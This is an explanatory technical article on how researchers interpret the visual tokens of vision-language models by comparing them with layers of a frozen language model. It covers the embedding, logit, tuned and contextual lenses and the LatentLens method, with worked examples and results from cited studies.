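# Comparing visual tokens with the layers of a frozen language model

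## How a frozen language model takes in an image

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Most such models connect two existing networks, a vision encoder and a language model. The vision encoder turns an image into a list of vectors, and the language model has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word. A third, smaller network, called the connector, converts the encoder's vectors into vectors of the width that the language model accepts. In the simplest version, training changes only the connector. The language model is called "frozen" because its weights stay as text training left them, yet the combined system can still describe a photograph. To find out why this works, researchers compare the vectors that represent pieces of an image with the vectors that the same language model computes for words.

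### From patches to visual tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which first cuts an image into square patches. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, cut into patches P pixels wide, gives N = HW/P² patches, so a 336 × 336 photograph with 14-pixel patches gives 24 × 24 = 576. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into one vector (1,024 numbers long in the "Large" size). The network adds another learned vector that marks the patch's position, and a stack of transformer blocks then mixes information among all the patches. The output is still one vector per patch, but each vector may now carry information from anywhere in the photograph.

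Three encoders recur in this research. They differ in how much language went into their training, which matters when comparing them with text. CLIP's training used a lot of it. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). In a batch of B pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (defined below) of the B true pairs and lowers it for the B² − B false ones. SigLIP (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, 2023) also learns from image-text pairs but scores each pairing separately as a match or a mismatch. For an image vector x and a text vector y, both of length 1, the loss is log(1 + exp(−z(t x·y + b))), where z is 1 for a match and −1 otherwise, and t and b are learned numbers.

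Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained DINOv2 without text, on 142 million images selected by visual similarity rather than by captions or other metadata. One copy of the network, the student, learns to reproduce the output of a second copy, the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's. The two copies receive different crops of the same image. The student also learns to match the teacher's output at patches masked out of the student's input. DINOv2 is a useful control because CLIP's training captions might be the reason a CLIP vector ends up resembling a word, and the encoder's training can't explain such a resemblance in the same way for DINOv2. The connector still learns from captions whichever encoder it is attached to, so using DINOv2 does not remove the influence of language entirely.

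### The input sequence and the caption loss

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, write the pipeline compactly. The encoder outputs v₁, …, v_N, and the connector maps each one to pᵢ = proj(vᵢ), a vector of the language model's width d (3,584 or 4,096 in their models). A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token selects one row of the language model's embedding matrix, giving e₁, …, e_M. The language model receives the two lists end to end:

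x = [p₁, …, p_N, e₁, …, e_M]

Each pᵢ is called a visual token, as are the later states at that position. If the connector is a linear map or an MLP (a small network of a few layers), each visual token corresponds to one patch. The Q-Former, a connector that Choraria, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Platonic Grounding for Efficient Multimodal Language Models*, condenses the whole image into 32 vectors, none of which corresponds to a particular patch.

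For training, researchers take an image, a short instruction and a caption, and minimise

L = − Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, image)

where the sum runs over the caption's tokens only. The loss is low when the language model gives high probability to each next token of the true caption. To reduce it, the training procedure computes how the error depends on each visual token, working backwards through every block of the language model, and then adjusts the connector. The language model's weights enter that calculation but receive no update, and neither do the encoder's. Krojer and colleagues trained nine pairings of encoder and language model in this way, each with a three-layer MLP as its connector.

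No term in this loss compares a visual token with the vector of any word. A connector could lower the loss with vectors that look nothing like text, as long as the right caption followed. So any resemblance between visual tokens and text in these models arose without direct pressure towards it. By contrast, *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a connector trained with a second loss term, which penalises visual tokens that a sparse autoencoder reconstructs badly. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds a model's internal vectors from a small number of active features. This one learned from text, so resemblance to text in such a model is partly a result of the added loss term.

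### Blocks, masking and layer numbers

A language model is a stack of transformer blocks. At each position in the sequence it keeps one running vector, the hidden state, and each block adds to it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues write out this scheme for the vision transformer, and apart from details it also holds for the language models here. With h(ℓ) for the hidden state after ℓ blocks:

```
m(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(Norm(h(ℓ−1)))
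h(ℓ) = m(ℓ)   + MLP(Norm(m(ℓ)))
```

Attention brings in information from other positions, while the MLP works on one position at a time. Because both outputs are added to the vector, h(ℓ) equals the original input vector plus everything that blocks 1 to ℓ have added. Norm rescales the vector to a standard size before each step, but the step's output is added to the unscaled vector. A very long vector therefore changes direction only slightly unless the blocks add something of comparable length.

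In a language model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. This restriction, called causal masking, stops the model from copying the next word during training instead of predicting it. Suppose 576 visual tokens come first, followed by the question "What colour is the bus?" The hidden states of the visual tokens cannot contain anything from the question in any layer, and they would be the same if the question were about the number of passengers. The model can use the question to pick out the bus only at the text positions, which attend back to the image. Visual tokens could draw on any text placed before them, so the order matters when interpreting an experiment. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025), for instance, puts 256 visual tokens directly after the marker that opens the sequence.

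The mask also applies among the patches, so inside the language model no patch can draw on the ones after it. But the vision encoder has already let every patch attend to every other. Words don't go through an earlier stage like this, so in "stone tower with gold clocks", the hidden state at "tower" contains nothing about the clocks, while the hidden state at "clocks" can draw on the whole phrase.

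The layer index counts completed blocks. In a model with three blocks there are four layers to compare:

```
layer 0   connector output (for a patch) or embedding row (for a word)
   ↓ block 1
layer 1   output of block 1
   ↓ block 2
layer 2   output of block 2
   ↓ block 3
layer 3   output of block 3
   ↓ final normalisation and output matrix
scores for the next token
```

Not all papers and software libraries count this way. Where a source uses another convention, its figures are converted below, with a note.

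### Cosine similarity and the inner product

To ask which word a visual token resembles, one needs a measure of closeness, and two are in common use. The inner product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(h, a) = h·a / (‖h‖ ‖a‖)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on direction. It can disagree with the dot product about which neighbour is nearest. Let h = (3, 4, 0) be a visual token, and let a = (4, 3, 0) and d = (30, 0, 40) be the vectors of two words.

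| Candidate | Length | Inner product with h | Cosine with h |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (4, 3, 0) | 5 | 24 | 0.96 |
| d = (30, 0, 40) | 50 | 90 | 0.36 |

The nearest word to h is d by inner product and a by cosine. The vector d ranks first by inner product because it is long. If its length were 5, its inner product with h would be 9 instead of 90. The length of h doesn't affect either ranking because it scales every candidate's score by the same factor. If all the candidates have the same length, the two measures rank them identically.

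A cosine of 0.36 can be large in 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. However, hidden states are not random directions, and they can share a component that raises all their cosines, so a raw value means little without a baseline.

### Early evidence that a fixed language model can use images

Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, built a system called Frozen around a language model with 7 billion weights. They kept those weights fixed and trained a vision encoder from scratch on about three million captioned images, passing the error back through the language model. The encoder turned each image into two vectors, placed in front of the caption. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, Frozen scored 29.5% with no worked examples in the prompt and 38.2%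 with four. When they fine-tuned the language model as well, the scores fell to 24.0% and 29.2%. They argue that because captioned images are far scarcer than text, fine-tuning on them damages the model's ability to generalise.

Many questions about photographs have a likely answer that requires no photograph, so these scores need a baseline. A version trained with blacked-out images reached 26.2% and 33.3%, which means the images added a modest three to five points. Frozen is also limited evidence of similarity between vision and language, because its encoder learned from the language model's errors and could have shaped its whole output to suit that one model.

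Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, froze the encoder too and trained only a single linear map into GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion weights. For their CLIP encoder, the map has 3,072 × 4,096 entries, about 12.6 million, or roughly 0.2% as many as the language model has weights. They hypothesized that the two networks represent concepts in the same way up to a linear transformation. On VQA questions, the CLIP version scored 33.3% with no examples and 40.3% with four, against 20.6% and 37.0% for a language model given no image. The advantage fell from 12.7 percentage points with no examples to 3.3 with four, which suggests that part of the initial advantage came from prompting the right form of answer.

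BEIT, an encoder trained on images alone, gave the more telling result. On photographs of animals, captions named the right animal 59% of the time with CLIP, 13% with BEIT and 0.4% with an untrained encoder. When captions named the wrong animal, it was about as close to the right one with BEIT as with CLIP. Both scored around 0.8 on a measure of closeness in a taxonomy of word meanings, where random pairs score about 0.4. So with BEIT, the linear map conveyed the kind of animal in the picture but largely failed to convey its name. Merullo and colleagues point out two weaknesses in their evidence. The encoders supplied different numbers of visual tokens (144 for CLIP, 196 for BEIT), and a language model that has produced "the beach" may go on to "building a sandcastle" because the phrases often occur together in text, even if the encoder did not detect a sandcastle.

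### The puzzle, and the case for freezing

Until the connector was attached, every vector that entered the language model at layer 0 was a row of its embedding matrix. Visual tokens are new vectors, and the blocks that process them were never trained on them. A good caption proves that information about the image gets through, but not what form it takes. The connector might map each patch to a vector near the embedding of a fitting word, or near the kind of vector that a word turns into several blocks later, once context has been mixed in. Or it might use directions that ordinary text hardly uses but that happen to push the later blocks towards the right caption.

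Visual tokens are best compared with the layers of a frozen language model, because its text representations stay fixed while the connector is trained. Venhoff and colleagues make this argument for their own design, in which the text representations are the ones the model had before it was connected to any image, so the connector has to do all the fitting. If image training also changes the language model's weights, its hidden states for text change too, and a visual token may lie close to a word either because the connector moved the token or because fine-tuning moved the word's representation. Researchers must then also choose which version of the language model to take the text vectors from. For Qwen2-VL, whose developers also trained its language model on images, Krojer and colleagues had to recompute the text vectors with the fine-tuned language model because those of the original Qwen2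 no longer matched.

Freezing the language model makes the comparison clean but lowers accuracy. Venhoff and colleagues' frozen model, built on the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2, answered 39.6% of questions correctly on GQA, a test of reasoning about photographs, while the fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 answered 62.0% correctly. LLaVA-1.5 is also more than three times as large, so freezing can't explain the whole gap. Most vision-language models that people use are fine-tuned, so a pattern found in frozen models has to be checked again in fine-tuned ones.

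## Labelling visual tokens with the model's own vocabulary

One way to find out what a visual token contains is to find the vocabulary item it most resembles. A language model has two vectors for each item. The item's row in the embedding matrix represents it in the input, and its row in the output matrix is used to score it as a possible next token. The embedding lens compares a hidden state with the embedding rows, and the logit lens compares it with the output rows. The tuned lens also uses the output rows but first applies a learned correction to the hidden state.

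Krojer and colleagues describe this kind of lookup as a procedure with three steps. It starts from a hidden state h and a set of candidate labels, where label j has a reference vector rⱼ:

1. Compute a score sⱼ = f(h, rⱼ) for every candidate.
2. Keep the k candidates with the highest scores (five, in their experiments).
3. Return the labels of those candidates.

| Lens | What it looks up | Reference vectors | Score |
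|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | h | embedding rows | cosine similarity |
| Logit lens | h, normalised | output rows | inner product |
| Tuned lens | Ah + b, normalised | output rows | inner product |

Different reference vectors can give the same hidden state different labels. Suppose h = (3, 1) and the vocabulary contains only "couch" and "potato". If their embedding rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their cosines with h are 0.95 and 0.32, so the embedding lens returns "couch". If their output rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0), their inner products with h are 1 and 3, so the logit lens without normalisation returns "potato". A trained model could well have such output rows, because "potato" often follows "couch" in text.

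### The embedding lens

The embedding lens scores each vocabulary item i by cos(h, eᵢ), the cosine similarity between the hidden state h and the item's embedding row eᵢ. The connector's output enters the language model where embedding rows normally go, so the lens can help check whether the connector has learned to produce similar vectors. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for using this lens. At layer 0 no block of the language model has run, so a fitting label there must come from the vision encoder and the connector, whereas a fitting label at layer 20 might come from the language model.

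They tested the lens on COCO, a collection of photographs with annotated objects. In the shallow and middle layers of LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL, it recovered more of the annotated names than the logit lens did. But the test was lenient, because a name counted as recovered if it was among the top five labels of any visual token. In an image with 576 visual tokens, each name had 2,880 chances to match. In a stricter count, Fan and colleagues looked only at visual tokens inside an object's bounding box. About 2% of these had the object's name among their labels at layer 0, and about 10% did from the seventh layer on.

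To see what the remaining tokens contain, Fan and colleagues grouped the layer-0 visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B by taking one token as an anchor and collecting every token in the same image whose cosine with it was at least 0.9. They then compared the clusters across photographs. The largest cluster, whose tokens they call dead, held about 30% of an image's visual tokens. Its average vector was almost the same in every photograph, with a cosine above 0.98 between images, and its nearest embedding rows were those of punctuation marks and word fragments.

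Sink tokens are also nearly identical from image to image. They are named after "attention sinks", positions that receive a lot of attention but carry little content. Using thresholds from earlier work, Fan and colleagues identified one kind by an unusually long output vector in the CLIP encoder and the other by unusually large values in particular entries of the language model's hidden state. The embedding lens labels the two kinds "igh" and "jav". Fan and colleagues call the remaining tokens, about 60% of all visual tokens, "alive". These lie closer to the text embeddings, and a single one may have labels for an object, its colour and a number.

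Labels alone can't show that a dead token is useless, since its content might be in a form that the embedding matrix doesn't capture. So Fan and colleagues removed each group at the input and measured accuracy again:

| Removed from LLaVA-1.5-7B | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Hallucination tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
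| All sink tokens | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| All dead tokens | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| The same number of alive tokens | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |

Almost all of the gain from removing dead tokens comes from locating objects. On the other tasks, the model performed about as well without them. This is good evidence that, in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a meaningless label on a dead token reflects a lack of useful content. But the pattern may not extend far beyond the LLaVA-1.5 family. LLaVA-1.5-13B shows nearly the same clusters, but Fan and colleagues did not find them in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL. They trace the dead tokens to the last few layers of the CLIP encoder, where these tokens separate from the rest at around layer 21.

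In other models, a meaningless label is harder to interpret. Krojer and colleagues found that the share of visual tokens with a fitting label depended heavily on the language model, even when the encoders were the same. This suggests that the embedding matrix is sometimes the wrong source of labels. It has only one row per vocabulary item, regardless of context, and many items are only parts of words. "Belfry" may be split into "b", "elf" and "ry", and a reader could not tell from any of these that the patch shows a bell tower.

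### The logit lens

The logit lens began as a tool for text. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist took hidden states from the middle of GPT-2, a text-only language model, and put them through the step that normally follows the last block. If U is the output matrix, the lens computes

logits = U · Norm(h(ℓ))

which gives one score, or logit, for each of GPT-2's 50,257 vocabulary items. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The first few layers often gave nonsense. Later ones gave words of the right kind, and then increasingly good guesses at the next token. After "an aut", an intermediate layer favoured "oreceptor" before the model settled on "oregressive". The early layers almost never gave back the input token, even though GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output.

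Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the method in a way that makes its main weakness clear. Let F(j) be what block j adds to the hidden state, and let L be the number of blocks. Then

```
model's output = U · Norm( h(ℓ) + F(ℓ+1) + … + F(L) )
logit lens     = U · Norm( h(ℓ) )
```

The lens treats everything the remaining blocks add as zero. At layer L no blocks remain, so the lens gives the model's actual output. At layer 2 of a 32-block model, it leaves out the contributions of 30 blocks, so its error can be much larger.

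The lens also works only if the hidden states use roughly the same directions for the same things in every layer. nostalgebraist points out that a network could rotate its vectors at each layer and still compute exactly what GPT-2 computes, and the lens would then return gibberish. Ordinary training makes this less likely, because each block adds to its input instead of replacing it and the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones, but neither rules it out. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens failed to give plausible predictions for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top label was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers, so the kind of information the lens returns also varies between models.

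### Object names at the positions of patches

It was not obvious that this would work on images. A text model learns to predict the next token at every position, but training a vision-language model on captions or answers involves no scored predictions at the patch positions. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) tested the method on LLaVA-1.5, which has a fine-tuned language model. They took 170 COCO photographs with a fairly large annotated object and recorded the highest-scoring vocabulary item at each patch. In the best layer for each photograph, this item named the object's class at an average of 23.7% of the object's patches. The best layer was on average 25.7, out of 33 counting the input.

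Choosing the best layer separately for each photograph raises this figure, but counting only the class name lowers it, because many of the other labels were apt. Patches on a patterned sweater gave "swe", "diam" (presumably for "diamond") and "cross", and a child's face gave "look" and "gaz". Some labels were in Chinese or Korean. The lens worked much less well on Qwen2-VL-2B, where Neo and colleagues found only 6.5% correct names in the best layer. The names again appeared late, with the best layer averaging 25.1 out of 29.

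Neo and colleagues also found labels that did not seem to describe their patches. In a photograph of apples, numbers that might be a count of the fruit appeared at background positions. When they replaced those visual tokens with an average vector, the numbers still appeared and the model's description of the picture did not change. They suspect that the language model's own processing produced the numbers. If so, a label at a patch's position does not necessarily come from information in that patch.

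In the same month, Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, used the lens to ask whether a given object is in the picture at all. For an object name o, they define the model's internal confidence as

c(o) = the maximum, over all layers ℓ ≥ 1 and visual tokens i, of softmax(U h(ℓ)ᵢ)ₒ

that is, the highest probability that the lens gives the name anywhere in the image and at any depth. If a name consists of several tokens, they take the most probable one. On 5,000 COCO photographs and a list of 80 object names, this confidence was higher for objects that were present than for objects that were not. Jiang and colleagues then used it to pick out objects that a model had mentioned but that were not in the picture. Mean average precision, a measure of how well a score ranks true cases above false ones, improved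 by 22.45% in one of their two models and by 47.17% in the other.

One of those models was LLaVA-1.5. The other, InstructBLIP, has a frozen language model, so fine-tuning the language model on images can't explain the names. The test is easier than open-ended labelling, though, because a patch can raise the confidence for "dog" without "dog" being its top label, as long as absent objects get even lower probabilities. For LLaVA, Jiang and colleagues also mapped the highest probability at each patch and found that the bright areas coincided with the object. These maps segmented images about as well as the best methods that need no training for the task.

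*Encoded but Unused* (2026) reports a similar pattern in LLaVA, where the labels for patches on a plate are uninformative in early layers and become "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), however, the labels in layers 26 to 28 are mostly commas, articles and prepositions. Removing a component that the hidden states share with text in general changes them to words such as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". A late layer may therefore contain an object's name even when this shared component keeps the lens from showing it.

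### When the label is a prediction

The output matrix scores the next token, not the current one. As text passes through the blocks, the hidden state at "couch" gradually becomes a prediction of the word that follows. If a visual token resembles the word "couch" when it enters a frozen language model, the model may process it the same way.

Krojer and colleagues found such cases in images that contain written words, using a frozen OLMo language model with a CLIP encoder. Their own method compares visual tokens with words in real sentences. At one visual token, it gave "couch", the word in the image, while the logit lens gave "potato", which could plausibly follow "couch" but is not the content of the patch. In another case, the logit lens gave "Tomato", which they describe as a correct next-token prediction for the text in the picture.

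Photographs of objects seldom reveal this problem. The patch after a piece of dog usually shows more dog, so a label for the current patch and a prediction of the next one would be the same. Written text separates the two because neighbouring words differ. The object names in Neo and colleagues' experiment could be either, since matching a label to an object can't rule out a prediction. The logit lens therefore has problems both in early layers, where its calculation leaves out many blocks, and in late layers, where the hidden state may already represent the next word.

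### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to repair the early layers. They saw two faults in the logit lens. What the remaining blocks add is not zero on average, so leaving it out shifts the result. And the directions along which hidden states vary change gradually from layer to layer, so the output matrix misreads the earlier ones. A vector b(ℓ) corrects the shift and a d × d matrix A(ℓ) corrects the change of directions, where d is the width of the model:

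TunedLens(h(ℓ)) = U · Norm( A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ) )

Each layer has its own A and b, and the language model itself does not change. Training starts with A as the identity matrix and b as zero, at which point the tuned lens and the logit lens are the same. It then minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

where p is the model's final probability distribution at that position, q is the one that the lens gives, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two agree. No human labels enter the training. The only target is what the model itself ends up predicting.

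The correction works well on text. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average predictions of the logit lens differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion weights, differed from each other by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens greatly reduced the logit lens's bias and gave better predictions at every depth.

Krojer and colleagues tested whether the benefit carries over to visual tokens. They followed the original method closely, training one correction per layer on about 1.15 million visual tokens from 2,000 images. They used the three combinations of language model and encoder where the logit lens had done worst, and the one where it had done best. The table gives the percentage of visual tokens for which an automated judge judged at least one of the top five labels to fit, averaged over layers.

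| Language model and encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B with SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| LLaMA3-8B with DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 |
| OLMo-7B with CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 |

The correction helped slightly in one case and hurt in three. With OLMo and CLIP, it improved the early layers as intended, but in layers 24 to 31 the score fell by 31 to 44 percentage points.

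The tuned lens's training target is a likely explanation. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, point out that a visual token's final hidden state has no effect on the caption loss. Text positions have no later block in which to attend to it, so the gradient of the loss at that state is exactly zero. Training therefore optimizes the final distribution for text but not for visual tokens, where the label may be a comma or a guess at the next word. A tuned lens that met its objective perfectly would give every layer the last layer's labels, which could improve layers whose labels were worse but would worsen those whose labels were better.

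### Spreading content and missing context

In Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's analysis of the gradient, visual tokens in earlier layers influence the loss only through attention from other positions, and text positions attend weakly to most patches. For the layer before the last, they bound the gradient at a visual token by a constant times the attention it receives, weighted by the gradients at the attending text positions. Training on text output therefore does little to keep a patch readable as a word. They argue that the content of patches spreads to other positions, above all to text, and that visual tokens stop corresponding to their own part of the image. As evidence, they show logit-lens maps from Qwen2.5-VL that are scattered and hard to interpret.

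Part of this diagnosis needs qualification, because the image comes before the text in their input order, so causal masking keeps the text from changing the visual tokens. When a text position attends to a patch, it copies information from the patch without removing it. Their scattered maps show that the logit lens doesn't detect the object at its patches, but the content might still be there in another form.

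Their remedy is to train the model so that the lens works. For an object named v, with P′ the set of visual tokens inside its bounding box and P the set of all visual tokens, they add the term

```
LLL = − mean over s in P′      of log p(v | s)
      − mean over s not in P′  of log(1 − p(v | s))
```

where p(v | s) is the probability that the logit lens gives v at visual token s in the last layer. The term rewards "cat" on patches of the cat and penalises it elsewhere. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with half of this term added to the usual loss, and then used the maps to outline objects described in words. On the RefCOCO test, the overlap with the true outline was 63.2% for the original model, 65.1% after fine-tuning with the usual loss alone and 71.2% with the added term. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present was 86.8%, 90.5% and 93.9% in separate fine-tuning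 for that task. The method makes a model easier to inspect and somewhat better at its job. It doesn't reveal how visual tokens look in a model that nobody trained in this way, because it creates the resemblance to output rows that the lens then measures.

A different objection concerns the labels themselves. *Beyond Logit Lens* (Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that wrongly describes a person's hair as green when their jacket is green. The logit lens finds "green" in the image and so supports the wrong answer, because the vocabulary item "green" has the same output row whether it describes a jacket or hair.

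Their method, ContextualLens, replaces that row with the average hidden state, at one layer, of the tokens in the model's own answer. It then computes the cosine similarity between this average and every visual token at a chosen layer, and takes the highest value as the confidence that the image supports the answer. The two layers can differ. In InternLM-XComposer2-VL, pairing visual tokens from layer 13 with answer tokens from layer 27 was one of the two best combinations in every category of question. The table shows mean average precision for Qwen2-VL-7B, with 250 test questions per category.

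| Question about | Random score | Logit lens | Probability of the answer | ContextualLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes, such as colour | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.911 |
| Comparisons | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.567 | 0.685 |
| Spatial relations | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.655 |
| Counts | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.956 | 0.889 |

The logit lens is hardly better than chance on attributes, comparisons and spatial relations, and the contextual vectors improve on it in all three. For counts, the model's probability for its own answer is the better guide. Phukan and colleagues attribute this to the small overlap in meaning between an image patch of a car and the word "two".

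ContextualLens checks an answer that already exists and can't propose a label for an arbitrary patch. Its reference vectors also depend on the image, because the answer's tokens have attended to the visual tokens before the comparison. Some of the similarity may therefore come from information the model has copied from the image into those tokens.

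## Labelling visual tokens with words in context

Krojer and colleagues' method, LatentLens, avoids both problems of ContextualLens by taking its reference vectors from a large collection of ordinary phrases. The language model processes these phrases without an image, and there are enough of them to provide a candidate label for any patch. Each label is a word shown in the phrase it came from, such as "clocks" in "large stone tower with gold clocks".

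### The search

The first two steps happen once per language model, and the other three happen for each visual token:

1. Run every phrase in a text corpus through the language model.
2. At each token and each chosen layer ℓ′, store the hidden state together with its word, its phrase and ℓ′. The result is the reference index.
3. Take the hidden state of a visual token at layer ℓ.
4. Compute its cosine similarity with every state in the index.
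5. Return the k stored states with the highest cosines (five, in the paper's experiments), each with its word, phrase and layer.

Let h(ℓ)ᵢ be visual token i at layer ℓ, and let r(ℓ′)ⱼ be the state at layer ℓ′ of text token j, meaning one token in one particular phrase. The score is

s(j, ℓ′) = cos( h(ℓ)ᵢ, r(ℓ′)ⱼ )

and the search ranks all pairs (j, ℓ′) together. The two layer indices are independent. Setting ℓ′ = ℓ would give a same-layer comparison, but LatentLens makes a cross-layer comparison, in which ℓ′ runs over every stored layer. In a talk to the interpretability researchers of Bau Lab (2026), Krojer said that the plan had been to compare each layer with itself, until a bug that always used text layer 8 gave surprisingly good labels.

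In a small example, a visual token at layer 2 has the vector h = (2, 2, 1), which has length 3. The index contains two words, each stored at layers 2 and 8.

| Word, in its phrase | ℓ′ | Stored state | Length | Inner product with h | Cosine with h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "clocks" in "tower with gold clocks" | 2 | (6, 0, 8) | 10 | 20 | 20/30 = 0.67 |
| "tower" in "a brick tower" | 2 | (1, 2, −2) | 3 | 4 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
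| "clocks" in "tower with gold clocks" | 8 | (2, 1, 2) | 3 | 8 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| "tower" in "a brick tower" | 8 | (3, 4, 0) | 5 | 14 | 14/15 = 0.93 |

With k = 2, the search returns "tower" and then "clocks", both from layer 8. A same-layer comparison would include only the two states from layer 2 and would put "clocks" first, with a cosine of 0.67. Ranking by inner product would also put "clocks" first, because its vector is long. The typical length of a hidden state varies by layer, so searching across layers by inner product would tend to favour some layers.

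If k were 3, "clocks" would appear twice, once from each layer. Five labels can therefore include the same word more than once. For one patch in Qwen2-VL, the phrase "controls are on the center console" appears in two of the first three places.

### What the phrase adds to the word

Because of causal masking, words after the match cannot affect the stored state. For example, one visual token in OLMo-7B with DINOv2 matched "bald" in "the blue shirt the bald man has on". The vector stored at "bald" may contain information from "the blue shirt", but not from "man". A reader who finds that the whole phrase fits the image may therefore be crediting the search for words that did not affect the match.

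The phrase also helps with split words such as "belfry", because the software can look up the neighbouring pieces and show the whole word. Unlike the embedding matrix, the reference index has a separate state for each context, so one piece can have quite different states in different words. In Qwen2-7B with SigLIP, a visual token at layer 0 matched "tunic" in "man wearing white short sleeve tunic". The same vocabulary item, presumably "unic", also occurs in "two unicorns dancing together".

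Krojer and colleagues checked whether the surrounding text is useful to a reader. They drew 50 random cases in which their automated judge had accepted the top label and decided by hand whether the words before the match improved the description in each case.

| Effect of the preceding words | Share of the 50 cases |
|---|---|
| Better than the word alone | 64% |
| Neither better nor worse | 28% |
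| Misleading or irrelevant | 8% |

In "large stone tower with gold clocks", for instance, the context adds the material and the setting. The result is encouraging but rough. With 50 cases, the 64% could easily be off by ten points in either direction, and the people who developed the method judged the cases. The word fit in all 50 cases, so the test doesn't measure how often a phrase misleads when the word doesn't fit.

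### Building the reference index

The phrases come from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people described many separate regions in a few words each, such as "the door of a pickup truck". Each phrase usually describes one thing, and there are 2,991,848 phrases after duplicates are removed. Krojer told Bau Lab that the team had first tried Conceptual Captions, a set of image captions, but that its sentences were so long and random that the labels sometimes mentioned unrelated things.

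Krojer and colleagues store states from eight layers, leaving out layer 0, where a word's state contains no context yet. In a language model with 32 blocks, the stored layers are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24, 30 and 31. In Qwen2-7B, which has 28 blocks, the last two are 26 and 27. The stored layers are far apart in the middle of the model, so a visual token that most resembles text at layer 12 can only match a stored state from another layer, perhaps 8 or 16.

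Keeping every state would take almost 600 gigabytes if phrases averaged six tokens. Each of the eight layers would have about 18 million states, and a state with 4,096 entries takes about 4 kilobytes even at one byte per entry. The index therefore keeps at most 20 states per vocabulary item in each layer, chosen by reservoir sampling. The first 20 occurrences of an item fill the 20 places. After that, the n-th occurrence enters with probability 20/n and replaces one of the 20 at random. This gives every occurrence of an item the same chance of being in the final sample, without the program having to hold them all in memory.

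The phrases contain 26,862 different vocabulary items, so the cap allows at most 537,240 states per layer and about 4.3 million in all. The paper's count of about 2.5 million fits this limit only if it covers all eight layers, which would mean an average of about 12 states per item in each layer. The index stores each number in float8, which uses one byte instead of the four used by the usual float32. The index takes up about 26 gigabytes per language model. Building it takes about 13 hours on one graphics processor, according to the instructions published with Krojer and colleagues' code. The logit lens needs no such preparation because its reference vectors are already part of the model.

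### What the cap and the corpus leave out

The cap affects common words most. The index keeps every context of a word that occurs 15 times in the corpus, but if "dog" occurred in 20,000 phrases, each would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included. The search could still label a patch of wet fur "dog", but the phrase around it would be one of 20 chosen at random, and quite possibly none would mention water. Words that share a piece also share its 20 places, so a phrase containing "tunic" can take a place from one containing "unicorns".

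The corpus sets a firmer limit, because a word that never occurs in it can't be a label. Krojer and colleagues expect weaker results for specialised scientific images and non-Western cultural settings, which Visual Genome covers poorly. About 45 to 50% of the neighbours they found were nouns. They caution that this may partly reflect the corpus, since people describing regions of a photograph mostly name objects.

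The search also returns five labels even when no phrase in the corpus is close, and some of them are useless. For a patch in Qwen2-7B with DINOv2 at layer 8, two of the top three matches came from phrases where the annotator had added a doubt in brackets, beginning with "though". A low cosine is some sign of a poor match. In LLaMA3-8B with CLIP, the best cosines at layer 16 form two groups, one around 0.15 to 0.2 and the other 0.35 to 0.4. Krojer and colleagues suggest that the lower group could be background patches, or others with little meaningful content.

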